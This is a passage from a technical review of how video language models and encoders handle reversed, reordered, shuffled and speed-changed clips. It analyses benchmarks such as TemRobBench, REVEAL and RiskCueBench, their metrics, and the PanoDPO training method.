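Directional Semantic Coherence Score = r × (1 − c)

Here r is the share of changed predictions that switch to the opposite action, and c is the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the forward and reversed clips, where 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction. To score well, an encoder has to respond strongly to reversal and change its predictions to the opposite action.

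The main experiments used Something-Something, the dataset of people handling objects. The V-JEPA encoders scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. The order of the encoders was the same on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, with these results:

| Encoder | Accuracy, unaltered clips | Changed predictions that land on the opposite action | Similarity, forward and reversed | Score |
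|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 0.482 | 0.420 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 77.1% | 0.366 | 0.489 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 79.8% | 0.367 | 0.505 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 60.9% | 0.565 | 0.265 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 42.5% | 0.851 | 0.063 |

The second column gives the percentage of changed predictions that moved to the opposite action. An encoder that changes ten predictions and moves eight of them to the opposite action therefore scores 80%, while one that changes 500 and moves 300 scores 60%. The measure also favours accurate classifiers, because there is little reason to expect a wrong label to become the opposite of the true one. VideoPrism mislabelled roughly two thirds of the clips before reversal. Counting only the reversible clips that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and reporting how many of those moved to the opposite action, would avoid both problems.

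The similarity column doesn't have this weakness because it involves no predictions, and it still shows a large gap between V-JEPA and VideoPrism. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the gap. V-JEPA 1 was trained on about two million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet they respond to reversal almost equally. Alrasheed and colleagues credit the training objective, but the public encoders also differ in resolution and clip length, and they don't claim to have isolated the cause. V-JEPA 2.1 is the most accurate of the five but clearly less sensitive to direction than V-JEPA 2, so accuracy on ordinary clips is a poor predictor of this sensitivity.

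### TemRobBench: putting the steps of a task in an unusual order

A video LLM can fail even if its encoder preserves the order, because the language model may already be biased toward a particular answer. In May 2025, *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* introduced TemRobBench, which tests for this. It has 1,686 multiple-choice questions on 562 instructional videos, which average 107 seconds and 6.4 events. The videos come from COIN, a dataset in which people have marked and described each step.

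The edit rearranges whole steps. "Light disorder" swaps two neighbouring steps once, and "severe disorder" makes several random swaps. The model then chooses the order of events in the video from four options. The correct option gives the edited order. Another, the benchmark's "shortcut" option, gives the original order, which is usually the sensible way to do the job. The other two match neither the edited nor the original video.

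The flip rate counts how often a model falls for the shortcut. The notation is the same as for the resist rate, with y′ for the new right answer and s for the shortcut:

Flip rate = #[f(V, q) = y and f(p(V), q) = s] / #[f(V, q) = y]

Weak flip rate = #[f(V, q) = y and f(p(V), q) ≠ y′] / #[f(V, q) = y]

For a reordered video, the shortcut is the original answer, so s = y. The flip rate is then the share of correct answers that stay the same, which is 100% minus the temporal sensitivity score. The weak flip rate counts every answer except the new correct one, so it is the stricter measure.

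The benchmark has 16 entries: 13 models and larger versions of three of them. All are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. The table shows seven entries and the scores that random guessing would give. The last column comes from a repeat test described below.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Flip rate | Weak flip rate | Right in at least 3 of 4 rounds, reordered |
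|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 16.8% | 82.3% | 91.6% | 16.7% |
| InternVL2.5 (13B) | 60.7% | 24.7% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 24.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (7B) | 55.5% | 26.4% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 54.9% | 24.6% | 83.7% | 93.7% | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 48.0% | 29.2% | 72.2% | 86.2% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-Hound (7B) | 35.3% | 26.5% | 60.3% | 84.9% | 0.7% |
| VideoChat2 (7B) | 33.4% | 26.5% | 28.4% | 74.1% | 3.3% |
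| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 5.1% |

GPT-4o did best on the original videos and worst on the reordered ones, where it scored 16.8%. That is well below the 25% that guessing would give, because the model kept choosing the usual order.

GPT-4o's results look much like those of a model that ignores the video. It gave the new right answer on only 8.4% of the questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Its overall accuracy of 16.8% implies that it answered about 34% of the other questions correctly. A model that used only the options, and picked the same one for each question in both runs, would get none of the first group right. In the second group, it would be right whenever its original wrong choice was the edited order, which is one time in three if it has no preference among the wrong options. This comparison assumes that both runs offered the same four options. It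 also suggests that much of GPT-4o's 67.1% on the original videos came from knowledge of how people usually do these tasks, which a run without the video could confirm.

#### Why a good flip rate can be misleading

VideoChat2 has the lowest flip rate of all 16 entries, but it isn't the most robust model. Its flip rate, weak flip rate and accuracy after the edit are all within four points of random guessing. A flip rate near 25% is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the model was clearly better than chance on the original videos.

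To check for lucky answers, the paper tested each model on the reordered videos four times, moving the correct option to a different position each time, and counted a question only if the model got it right at least three times. Scores for GPT-4o and the larger InternVL2.5 barely fell. LLaVA-Hound's score fell from 26.5% to 0.7%, which the paper attributes to guessing. But a model guessing at random would pass about 5.1% of the questions, while one that always picks the same letter would be right exactly once in four rounds and pass none. Six of the 16 entries scored below 5.1%, so they probably favoured certain letters.

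The position of the options also affects the flip rate. If the options stay in the same places before and after the edit, a model that always answers "A" keeps all its originally correct answers, and its flip rate is 100%. A high flip rate could therefore come from a preference for a letter rather than from common knowledge. ShareGPT4Video has a flip rate of 65.9% but passes only 0.6% of the questions in the repeat test, so its flip rate is hard to interpret. Shuffling the options for both the original and the edited video would separate the two causes.

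The flip rate also depended on the number of swaps. It was nearly 100% after a single swap of neighbouring steps and lower after several swaps. The paper suggests that the model sees a familiar-looking video and defaults to the usual order. A simpler explanation is that one swap leaves the correct option and the shortcut nearly identical, with only two neighbouring steps exchanged. After several swaps, the two lists differ in many places, so a model that has picked up even a little of the order can tell them apart.

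#### When the text gives the wrong order

TemRobBench also leaves some videos unchanged but lists their events in the wrong order in the prompt. The model has to say in what order two of the events happened in the video, and it can take a shortcut by relying on the list. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.6% to 57.9%, with a flip rate of 19.0%, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 81.8% to 21.2%, with a flip rate of 60.3%.

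These drops are hard to compare with the ones for reordered video, because the clean run included the list in its correct order. A model could answer the clean questions correctly just by reading it. When the list is wrong, the model loses that help and also receives misleading information. A run with no list would provide a video-only baseline for measuring the harm from the wrong list.

#### PanoDPO: training a model to depend on the video

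The same paper proposes a remedy, PanoDPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. PanoDPO adds pairs with the same answer but a different video, and pairs that differ only in whether misleading text accompanies the question. For the video pairs, it minimises

Loss = −log σ( β log [π(y | x, v) / π₀(y | x, v)] − β log [π(y | x, v′) / π₀(y | x, v′)] )

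Here x is the question, y the correct answer, v the original video and v′ a damaged copy. π is the model being trained, π₀ is its starting version, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength. The loss falls when the correct answer becomes more likely with the original video than with the damaged one, so training encourages the model to rely on the video.

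These are the results for LLaVA-OneVision on reordered videos:

| Version | Right in at least 3 of 4 rounds | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.8% | 72.2% |
| With an instruction to focus on the video | 8.9% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.6% | 69.4% |
| PanoDPO | 16.6% | 55.5% |

Telling the model to rely on the video made almost no difference. PanoDPO helped, but more than half of the originally correct answers still flipped. LLaVA-Hound improved less on this measure, from 60.3% to 56.4%. PanoDPO didn't harm general ability on three ordinary benchmarks, and LLaVA-OneVision's score on Video-MME rose from 58.2% to 60.9%.

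The result depended on how the training videos were damaged. Training on shuffled frames lowered the flip rate to 55.5%, compared with 59.7% for frames with a fifth of the picture cropped away and 60.4% for videos with half their frames blank. Shuffling also carries a risk that the paper doesn't measure. If a training question asks about the colour of a shirt, the right answer is the same after shuffling, but the loss still trains the model to give that answer a lower probability. The model could become both more sensitive to shuffling and less stable. Anyone testing a model trained this way should also shuffle videos for questions that don't depend on order and check that the answers stay the same.

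### REVEAL: newer models on reordered, shuffled and cut videos

Sethuraman and colleagues built REVEAL, a benchmark of five stress tests, and published results for 12 models in 2026. In one test, which is similar to TemRobBench, the steps of cooking videos are rearranged and models must identify what happened first, what happened last, or the order of the steps. The researchers also asked the same questions about a black video, for which the correct choice is an option declining to answer.

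| Model or viewer | Reordered steps | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4% | 15.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6% | 14.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the other models on reordered steps. The test differs too much from TemRobBench for a direct comparison with GPT-4o's 16.8%, but it shows that a video LLM can often follow steps that appear in an unexpected order. Within the Qwen family, the 72B version did worse than the 7B one.

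Gemini usually reported the order on screen when a video had footage, but on black videos it nearly always gave an answer instead of declining. GPT-5-nano declined much more often on black videos. If it also declined more often on real videos, that could account for part of its low score on reordered steps.

In REVEAL, choosing the usual order of steps accounted for between 56% and 70% of each model's errors, compared with 2.6% of human errors. These figures pool results from reordered, black and unrelated videos, so they aren't flip rates for reordering. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few errors on reordered or unrelated videos. If the three sets were of equal size, about 61% of its errors came from the black videos.

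#### Noticing that something is wrong with the order

A separate test in REVEAL measures whether models detect alterations to household videos from the Charades dataset. Spatial anomalies alter the look of the picture, for example with an inserted object, a colour shift or noise. Temporal anomalies are shuffled frames, scenes mixed together and cuts of several seconds. They don't include reversal, which REVEAL tests separately. In a further test, REVEAL removes a step from a video and asks the model to pick the remaining sequence from four options.

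| Model or viewer | Spatial anomalies | Temporal anomalies | Sequence with a step removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.0% | 97.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 15.7% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8% | 9.3% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4% | 3.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 2.9% | 32.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched people on spatial anomalies but found less than a third of the temporal ones. Qwen2.5-VL's spatial score almost tripled from the 7B version to the 72B version, but its temporal score didn't change. The models had several chances to mention the problem, because the prompt asked for a description, a general judgement about anomalies and an answer about the specific kind of change. GPT-4o-mini marked the responses and counted partly right ones as correct.

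Still, the comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people watching a shuffled video see the picture jerk many times a second. The open models received 64 still frames, in which a shuffle appears only as an odd sequence of scenes and a cut may leave almost no trace. Showing people the same 64 frames would reveal how much of the evidence survived sampling. Separate scores for shuffling, mixing and cutting would also help, because Gemini could have reached the same average by finding a third of each kind or nearly all of one. The scoring covers only altered clips, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report a fault in an untouched video.

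Models did better at choosing the remaining sequence than at describing it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised a video with a missing step, 38% of its summaries were free of invented content, compared with 78% for people. It tended to fill in the step that usually comes next. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide a failure that appears when the model writes freely.

Xue and colleagues had already used reversal to make videos contradict common sense in their 2025 arrow-of-time benchmark. Sethuraman and colleagues credit the benchmark with creating genuine contradictions, but point out that it covers only one kind of failure and includes no analysis of the models' internal workings.

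### Is the order missing or ignored?

A model that describes a reversed clip as running forwards might have lost the information about direction early on, or it might have kept that information and not used it. Sethuraman and colleagues used linear probes to try to determine which happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activations. If it can distinguish forward clips from reversed ones, the activations at that stage contain information about direction.

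| Stage in the model | Probe accuracy, forward or reversed (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% |
| Projector (passes the encoder's output to the language model) | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% |

Camera movement gave a different pattern. A probe that had to distinguish zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right reached only 39.3% accuracy at the encoder and between 32% and 37% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the model never properly encodes camera movement, but does encode the direction of time and later overrides it with expectations about how events unfold. If so, changes to the language model could in principle restore information about the direction of time, but not information about camera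 movement that it never received.

The evidence that direction is present at the start is weaker than the 73.1% suggests. At the encoder, the probe received frame descriptions in playing order, so it could have learned that a full glass usually comes before an empty one and inferred the direction from that, even if the encoder had processed every frame separately. The researchers found no attention between different groups of frames in this encoder, so it may only have passed on the frames in order, without computing a direction.

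Inside the language model, the probe read only the last visual token, so its results aren't comparable with those from the encoder. Results from different layers of the language model can be compared because they come from the same kind of probe. The fall from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18 shows that direction is no longer easy to read at that token. The information could have moved to the tokens of the question, or taken a form that a linear probe can't detect. Showing that the model overrides direction would require changing the internal signal and checking whether the answer changes. The paper says that its related findings on attention need this kind of experiment.

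#### The mosaic control

A model might fail on altered videos because they are unlike anything in its training data, in which case the failure shows nothing about how it handles time. REVEAL has a control for this possibility, which it developed for a different edit. In that test, each frame becomes four copies that each show only about 19% of the picture in narrow strips, so the model has to combine them to make out the scene. People kept 97% of their correct answers on one set of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the same set fell from 74% to 8%.

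For the control, the researchers cut a still picture into quarters and showed them either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. Each question required information from more than one quarter.

| Model or viewer | Quarters one after another | Quarters in a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |
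| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |

Every model did much better with the grid, so the models could read the content and answer the questions when all the evidence was in one picture. The paper argues that unfamiliar input would have hurt both versions equally, but the grid puts the four quarters back in their proper places, and the resulting original picture is a much more familiar input than a video that shows one quarter at a time. The control therefore doesn't fully separate difficulty with combining frames from difficulty with unusual videos.

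It also provides little evidence about reversed or shuffled clips, since it involves neither. For reversal, testers can better answer the sceptic by using reversible actions such as opening a drawer, because a wrong answer is then hard to blame on unfamiliar input. For reordering, they can use tasks whose steps have no fixed order, such as adding pepper and salt. If the model reports the order shown in the video for these tasks but not when the order is unusual, its expectations are the likely cause.

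### When reordering changes nothing

Sometimes a model's score barely changes, whatever order the frames are in. *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,648 clips of traffic, protests, possible arson and ships near a dock. Some clips stop just before an accident or attack, and others show harmless scenes. The model has to say whether there is a risk. The researchers shuffled the frames, swapped the two halves of each clip, or reversed the clip.

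The table gives F1 scores averaged over models, where 1 is perfect.

| Version of the clip | Car crash | Protest | Arson | Ship collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Halves swapped | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Reversed | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The paper describes this as a loss of 1% to 3%, although four of the twelve altered scores are slightly higher than the originals. Luo and colleagues conclude that current models lack genuine temporal reasoning and rely on what single frames show.

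The other possibility is that the task doesn't need the order. If a man has poured petrol over a floor and is holding a lighter, one frame is enough to see the danger. This fits the researchers' finding that when models received only the last frame of each clip, their average F1 was between 0.50 and 0.61 depending on the type of incident, about the same as with the whole clip. With only the first frame, it was 0.015 to 0.033 lower. But other clips depend on change over time, such as one in which the car in front suddenly brakes. A model that ignored movement would miss those and still do well on the clips with obvious danger, so the last-frame result is consistent with both explanations.

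A third explanation is that the models were right mostly by chance, so shuffling the frames couldn't make them much worse. A program that answered "risk" every time would get an F1 of 0.668 on car crashes, 0.619 on protests, 0.722 on arson and 0.640 on ships, and most of the models scored lower. The average of their accuracy on risky clips and their accuracy on harmless clips was between 57% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

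Sparse sampling doesn't explain the result for car crashes. The software originally took one frame a second, and the risky car clips last 1.4 seconds on average, so many of them supplied only one or two frames, which a shuffle often leaves in their original order. But when the researchers repeated the test at ten frames a second, the effect of reordering was almost the same.

The benchmark's summary measure, the Temporal Reasoning Difference, has a problem of its own. It is the average size of the change in F1 over the three edits, regardless of whether the score went up or down:

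Temporal Reasoning Difference = ( |F1 original − F1 shuffled| + |F1 original − F1 swapped| + |F1 original − F1 reversed| ) / 3

The measure ignores whether accuracy rises or falls, so random variation always pushes it above zero. If an edit changed one answer in five on the 502 car-crash clips, and right answers became wrong as often as the reverse, accuracy would still move by about 1.6 points on average. The published values range from 1.5 to 3.7 points, so the lower ones could be noise. Models that write out their reasoning had higher values than most of the others, which could mean that they are more sensitive to order or that their answers vary more from run to run. Running the models again on the unaltered clips would show how large the measure is when nothing has changed.

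The same measure can also miss real effects. If a reversal turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model's answers changed on 80 clips. Comparing the answers clip by clip avoids this.

To choose between the explanations, a tester could show the shuffled clips to people. People scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the original clips, so a drop would be easy to see. If they do equally well on the shuffled clips, the task doesn't require frame order, and ignoring it isn't a fault in a model. If they do much worse, the order holds evidence that the models aren't using. The clips that people can judge only in the right order would then test a model's use of frame order much better than the full set.

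## Changing playback speed evenly and unevenly

Changing the playback speed changes the correct answers to many questions about duration and pace, but not to questions about the order of events. It can also change which moments of the video the model receives, and this can affect the score more than the speed itself.

### Speed as a mapping from new time to source time

A function τ can describe any speed change. For each moment *t* of the new clip, τ(t) is the moment of the source video that appears on screen. The slope of τ is the playback speed. When the whole clip plays at double speed, τ(t) = 2t. A freeze has a slope of zero, and a reversal has a slope of −1.

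In a speed ramp, the slope varies in the course of the clip. Editors often change it gradually, but a ramp with a single step is easier to calculate. This one plays the first half of a 60-second clip at double speed and the second half at half speed:

τ(t) = 2t for 0 ≤ t ≤ 15

τ(t) = 30 + (t − 15)/2 for 15 < t ≤ 75

A stretch of ℓ seconds played at speed *v* lasts ℓ/v seconds. The first half therefore takes 15 seconds and the second takes 60, so the whole clip lasts 75 seconds.

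### Rendering the new clip

The new file needs a frame at regular intervals, usually 30 a second, but τ(t) often falls between two source frames. The software can produce the missing frame in three ways.

| Method | What it does | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Leaves out source frames to speed the clip up | Objects jump further between frames, but each frame has only its original motion blur; at 1.5 times speed, the jumps alternate between short and long |
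| Duplication | Repeats source frames to slow the clip down | Motion advances in small steps, like a very rapid stutter |
| Interpolation | Generates new frames between the source frames | Invented or smeared detail, especially where the source is already blurred |

When a video is slowed to half speed by interpolation, real and interpolated frames alternate. Software that samples one frame a second from a 30-frame-a-second file takes every thirtieth frame, so the model receives only real frames or only interpolated ones, depending on where the sampling starts.

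These artefacts can reveal that a clip has been edited. In *SpeedNet*, Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell normal clips from clips at double speed, which they made by dropping frames. They trained it on Kinetics, a dataset of human actions, and also tested it on Need for Speed, a set of videos filmed at 240 frames a second. The table shows how accuracy changed as they added safeguards one at a time. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

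| Training | Kinetics | Need for Speed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 96.9% | 57.4% |
| Clips resized at random | 90.0% | 57.7% |
| Rate of frame dropping also varied | 88.2% | 59.3% |
| Both versions of each clip also in the same training batch | 75.6% | 73.6% |

The network with the best Kinetics score had mostly learned traces specific to that dataset, which could include compression artefacts. The Kinetics score in the last row is lower but much more credible, because that network did almost as well on videos from another source. It couldn't have reached 100% without relying on such traces, since some clips contain no movement and a slow walk at double speed can look like a fast walk at normal speed.

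Artificially slowing footage also leaves traces. In *Seeing Fast and Slow*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on ordinary footage they had slowed down, and its output stuttered. Training on real slow-motion footage produced smooth movement.

A source filmed at a high frame rate avoids most of this. From a 240-frame-a-second recording, a tester can make 30-frame-a-second copies by keeping every eighth frame for normal speed, every fourth for half speed and every sixteenth for double speed. All three copies contain only real frames with the same short exposure. If the copies keep the sound, its pitch rises or falls with the speed unless the software corrects it. Wu and colleagues used these pitch shifts to detect speed changes automatically, so a model that receives the audio could do the same.

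### What sampling leaves of the change

An even speed change may test nothing if the model receives a fixed number of frames. Sixteen frames spread evenly over the 60-second clip are 3.75 seconds apart. At double speed, the clip lasts 30 seconds and the frames are 1.875 seconds apart, but each gap still covers 3.75 seconds of the source. The model therefore receives the same 16 pictures, to within a thirtieth of a second, and could detect the change only from timestamps, if it gets any.

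At one frame a second, double speed cuts the input from 60 frames to 30.

| Version of the 60-second clip | New length | Source time between frames, 16 frames in all | Frames at one a second | Source time between those frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 60 s | 3.75 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Double speed | 30 s | 3.75 s | 30 | 2 s |
| Half speed | 120 s | 3.75 s | 120 | 0.5 s |
| Ramp, double then half | 75 s | 9.4 s, then 2.3 s | 75 | 2 s, then 0.5 s |

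A frame limit can turn sampling at a fixed rate into sampling a fixed number of frames. With a target of two frames a second and a limit of 32, Qwen3-VL's software would send the model 32 evenly spaced frames from each of the normal, double-speed and half-speed clips. With a limit of 768, it would send 120, 60 and 240 frames, respectively. The same model can therefore appear sensitive to speed in one test but not in another.

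Dense sampling makes a change in speed visible in the frames. *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second* (2025) introduced F-16, a video LLM that receives 16 frames a second. If a door takes two seconds to open, F-16 receives 32 frames of the movement at normal speed. At double speed it receives 16, and the door moves twice as far between frames. F-16 accepts at most 110 seconds of video, so the 60-second clip would be too long at half speed.

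### How a ramp moves the frames

The ramp lasts 75 seconds, so 16 evenly spaced frames are about 4.7 seconds apart. If the software takes each frame from the middle of its interval, three fall on the first half of the source and 13 on the second, instead of eight on each. If it starts at the first frame of the clip instead, the split is four and 12.

The first half plays fastest and gets the fewest frames. An event there that lasts five seconds in the source takes only 2.5 seconds in the new clip. At normal speed, at least one sampled frame always showed the event, but after the ramp the chance of that is 53% (2.5/4.7). If the model then answers a question about the event wrongly, the likely cause is that none of its frames showed it. Questions about the second half could become easier because it gets more frames.

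A control can separate the effects of lost coverage from the effects of speed. The tester identifies which source moments the ramped clip supplied, then takes the frames at those moments from the clean clip and gives them their original timestamps.

| Run | Clip | Frames from the first and second halves |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clean, normal sampling | 8 and 8 |
| B | Ramped, normal sampling | 3 and 13 |
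| C | Clean, at the source moments of run B | 3 and 13 |

The difference in accuracy between runs A and C is the effect of coverage, and the difference between C and B comes from the altered timestamps and the rendering. If accuracy is 70% in run A, 61% in run B and 62% in run C, coverage accounts for eight of the nine points lost between A and B. If the model receives no timestamps, B and C contain the same pictures apart from rendering faults, so a difference between them can't be a response to speed.

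The tester can also match coverage by sampling the ramped clip unevenly, taking a frame every 1.9 seconds in the first part and every 7.5 seconds in the second. Each part then gets eight frames, as in run A.

For models that sample at a fixed rate, it helps to choose a ramp that keeps the clip's total length the same, although Run C is still necessary. Playing the first half of a 60-second clip at 1.5 times normal speed and the second at 0.75 times gives 20 + 40 = 60 seconds. At one frame a second, the model still receives 60 frames, but 20 now come from the first half and 40 from the second.

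#### An early test with uneven camera speed

Wang, Weng and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Continuous Perception Benchmark*, came close to testing a speed ramp. They rendered 200 videos in which a camera sweeps across a room for 20 seconds, and asked how many books, chairs or other objects appeared. In one condition the camera's speed varied, going from fast to slow, from slow to fast, or up and then down. If nothing else in the room moves, this looks the same as a speed ramp applied to a steady sweep.

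Gemini 1.5 Flash, a now-outdated model, gave the exact count in 12% of videos with a steady camera and 9% with an uneven one. It came within five of the right count in 52% and 48%, respectively. With 200 videos, the drop in exact counts is only six answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on both measures didn't change. These results are very weak evidence that uneven speed reduced accuracy.

The versions with other lengths are more informative because they show the difference between the two kinds of sampling. Camera speed is uneven in all three columns, and each score is the share of counts within five of the right answer.

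| Model | Frames received | 5-second video | 20-second video | 2-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 8 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| PLLaVA | 16 | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| VideoChat2 | 16 | 42% | 43% | 46% |
| Video-ChatGPT | 100 | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Fixed rate | 37% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fixed rate | 33% | 45% | 50% |

Both Gemini models did worse on the shortest videos and better on the longest. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed sampling rate gave Gemini too few frames of the five-second videos. The steadier scores of the models with a fixed number of frames fit this explanation, but those models counted so poorly that their scores had little room to fall. VideoChat2, for example, almost always answered between 10 and 12.

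### Which answers survive

In a speed test, the tester has to sort the questions by whether the mapping changes their answers. The table uses the speed ramp described earlier and a 60-second clip of someone skipping rope, with a jump every 0.4 seconds.

| Question | Normal speed | Double speed | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the person doing? | Skipping rope | Same | Same |
| How many jumps does the clip show? | 150 | 150 | 150 |
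| How many jumps per minute of the clip? | 150 | 300 | 120 on average |
| How long does the clip show the person skipping? | 60 s | 30 s | 75 s |
| Does the skipping get faster or slower on screen? | Neither | Neither | Slower |

If the clip showed several activities, their order would survive as well, because τ never runs backwards in a speed change.

A ramp can also change correct answers that an even speed change would preserve. An event halfway through the source appears 15 seconds into the 75-second ramped clip, so "in the middle" becomes "near the beginning". The answers to some questions about actions also depend on speed. At double speed, someone strolling may appear to be hurrying, so the tester should check any answer options that differ mainly in pace.

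Calculating durations from the mapping is safer than asking viewers. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate how long an action takes when they watch it in slow motion.

### Can models judge speed at all?

In *TempCompass*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of speed question. Absolute questions concern how fast an object moves or how fast a video plays, and relative questions compare the speeds of two objects. For controlled comparisons, they sped up or slowed down a clip and placed it above or below the original in the same picture. In some versions, the two copies play at the same speed.

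This layout solves the problem with fixed-number sampling because every sampled frame shows both copies at the same moment of the new clip. The faster copy is visibly further along, however few frames the model receives. The layout may also explain why Rahman found that models could answer TempCompass's speed questions from shuffled frames. The faster copy gets through more of the action, so its frames differ more from one another, whatever order they are in.

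Liu and colleagues tested eight video LLMs and three models built for still images, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the results on speed questions.

| Format | People | Guessing | Best image model | Best video LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 90.0% | 32.1% | 43.2% | 42.0% |
| Yes or no | 96.7% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Choosing a caption | 100% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 61.9% |
| Writing a caption | 100% | 32.4% | 29.6% | 32.7% |

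The video LLMs scored slightly above chance, but the image models did about as well, so these scores are poor evidence that the video LLMs perceived speed. The human scores are also imprecise because they appear to rest on about 30 answers per format, so 90% means about three mistakes.

#### Detecting and estimating speed without a comparison

To tell whether a clip's speed has been changed without a second copy for comparison, a model has to know how fast things normally move. The amount of movement in the picture isn't enough, because a person walking near the camera crosses more of the frame than one far away. When Benaim and colleagues trained a simple network on the average amount of movement in each frame, it scored only 55.8% on Kinetics. Their full network tended to make the same kind of mistake in extreme cases, when the camera or a nearby object moved very fast.

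Wu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on two-second clips, some of which change speed partway through. Gemini was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a program that measures movement between frames and 92.4% for a detector they had trained for the task. The gap may exaggerate Gemini's weakness. The description of this test doesn't give the frame rate, but at Gemini's default of one frame a second, a two-second clip would supply about two frames, too few to show a change of speed. The scoring also counted a change in the first or last third of a clip as "no change", so a model that correctly noticed one would be marked wrong unless the prompt explained the rule.

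In a second test, on 111 videos with known playback speeds, Wu and colleagues raised Gemini's sampling rate to eight frames a second. They calculated the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true speeds, where a correlation of 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Correlation with true speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.880 | Factor of 1.6 |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 0.735 | Factor of 1.9 |
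| Gemini 2.5, estimating repeatedly | 0.552 | Factor of 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.426 | Factor of 4.8 |

In the repeated version, the researchers adjusted the clip by Gemini's estimate, so that it should play at about normal speed, and then asked Gemini again. The experts could also adjust the playback until the movement looked natural. Gemini's result with repetition is therefore the fairer one to compare with theirs, and it was still much worse.

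#### A model can receive the speed and not use it

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, looked for where information about speed gets lost. They showed models two copies of a clip, one above the other, and asked whether one was faster than the other, slower or the same, a question that guessing would get right 33.3% of the time. They built a video LLM on a frozen V-JEPA encoder and trained one version on ordinary captions and questions. They trained another on the same data plus clips with altered speed, direction, order and other features, and questions about the changes. They used linear probes to measure how much information about speed was available at each stage.

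| Stage | Ordinary training | With altered clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe on the input to the language model | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| The model's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

With ordinary training, the model gave the same answer to a clip and its retimed counterpart 89% of the time, although the information had reached the language model. The added training provided stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it showed that the language model could use the information. The same added clips raised accuracy to 98.7% by the end of training with the V-JEPA encoder, but to only 55.7% with the SigLIP encoder, which encodes frames separately.

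Training a model on the direction of time didn't make it better at answering questions about speed. One version learned to tell forward clips from reversed ones with 95.9% accuracy, but its score on speed questions from ordinary benchmarks stayed at about 33%. A model that passes a reversal test may therefore still fail a speed test.

#### The closest thing to a ramp test

Researchers studied speed ramps before video LLMs existed. *Video-ReTime* (2022) trained a network on clips with varying speed to estimate each frame's speed, and this network recognised such variation better than networks trained on even speed-ups. There is very little similar work on video LLMs. The closest is by Kim and colleagues, who used clips in which the second half of the frames moves three times as fast as the first, a third as fast, or at the same speed. They gave the 32 frames evenly spaced timestamps, so a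 model couldn't get the answer from them.

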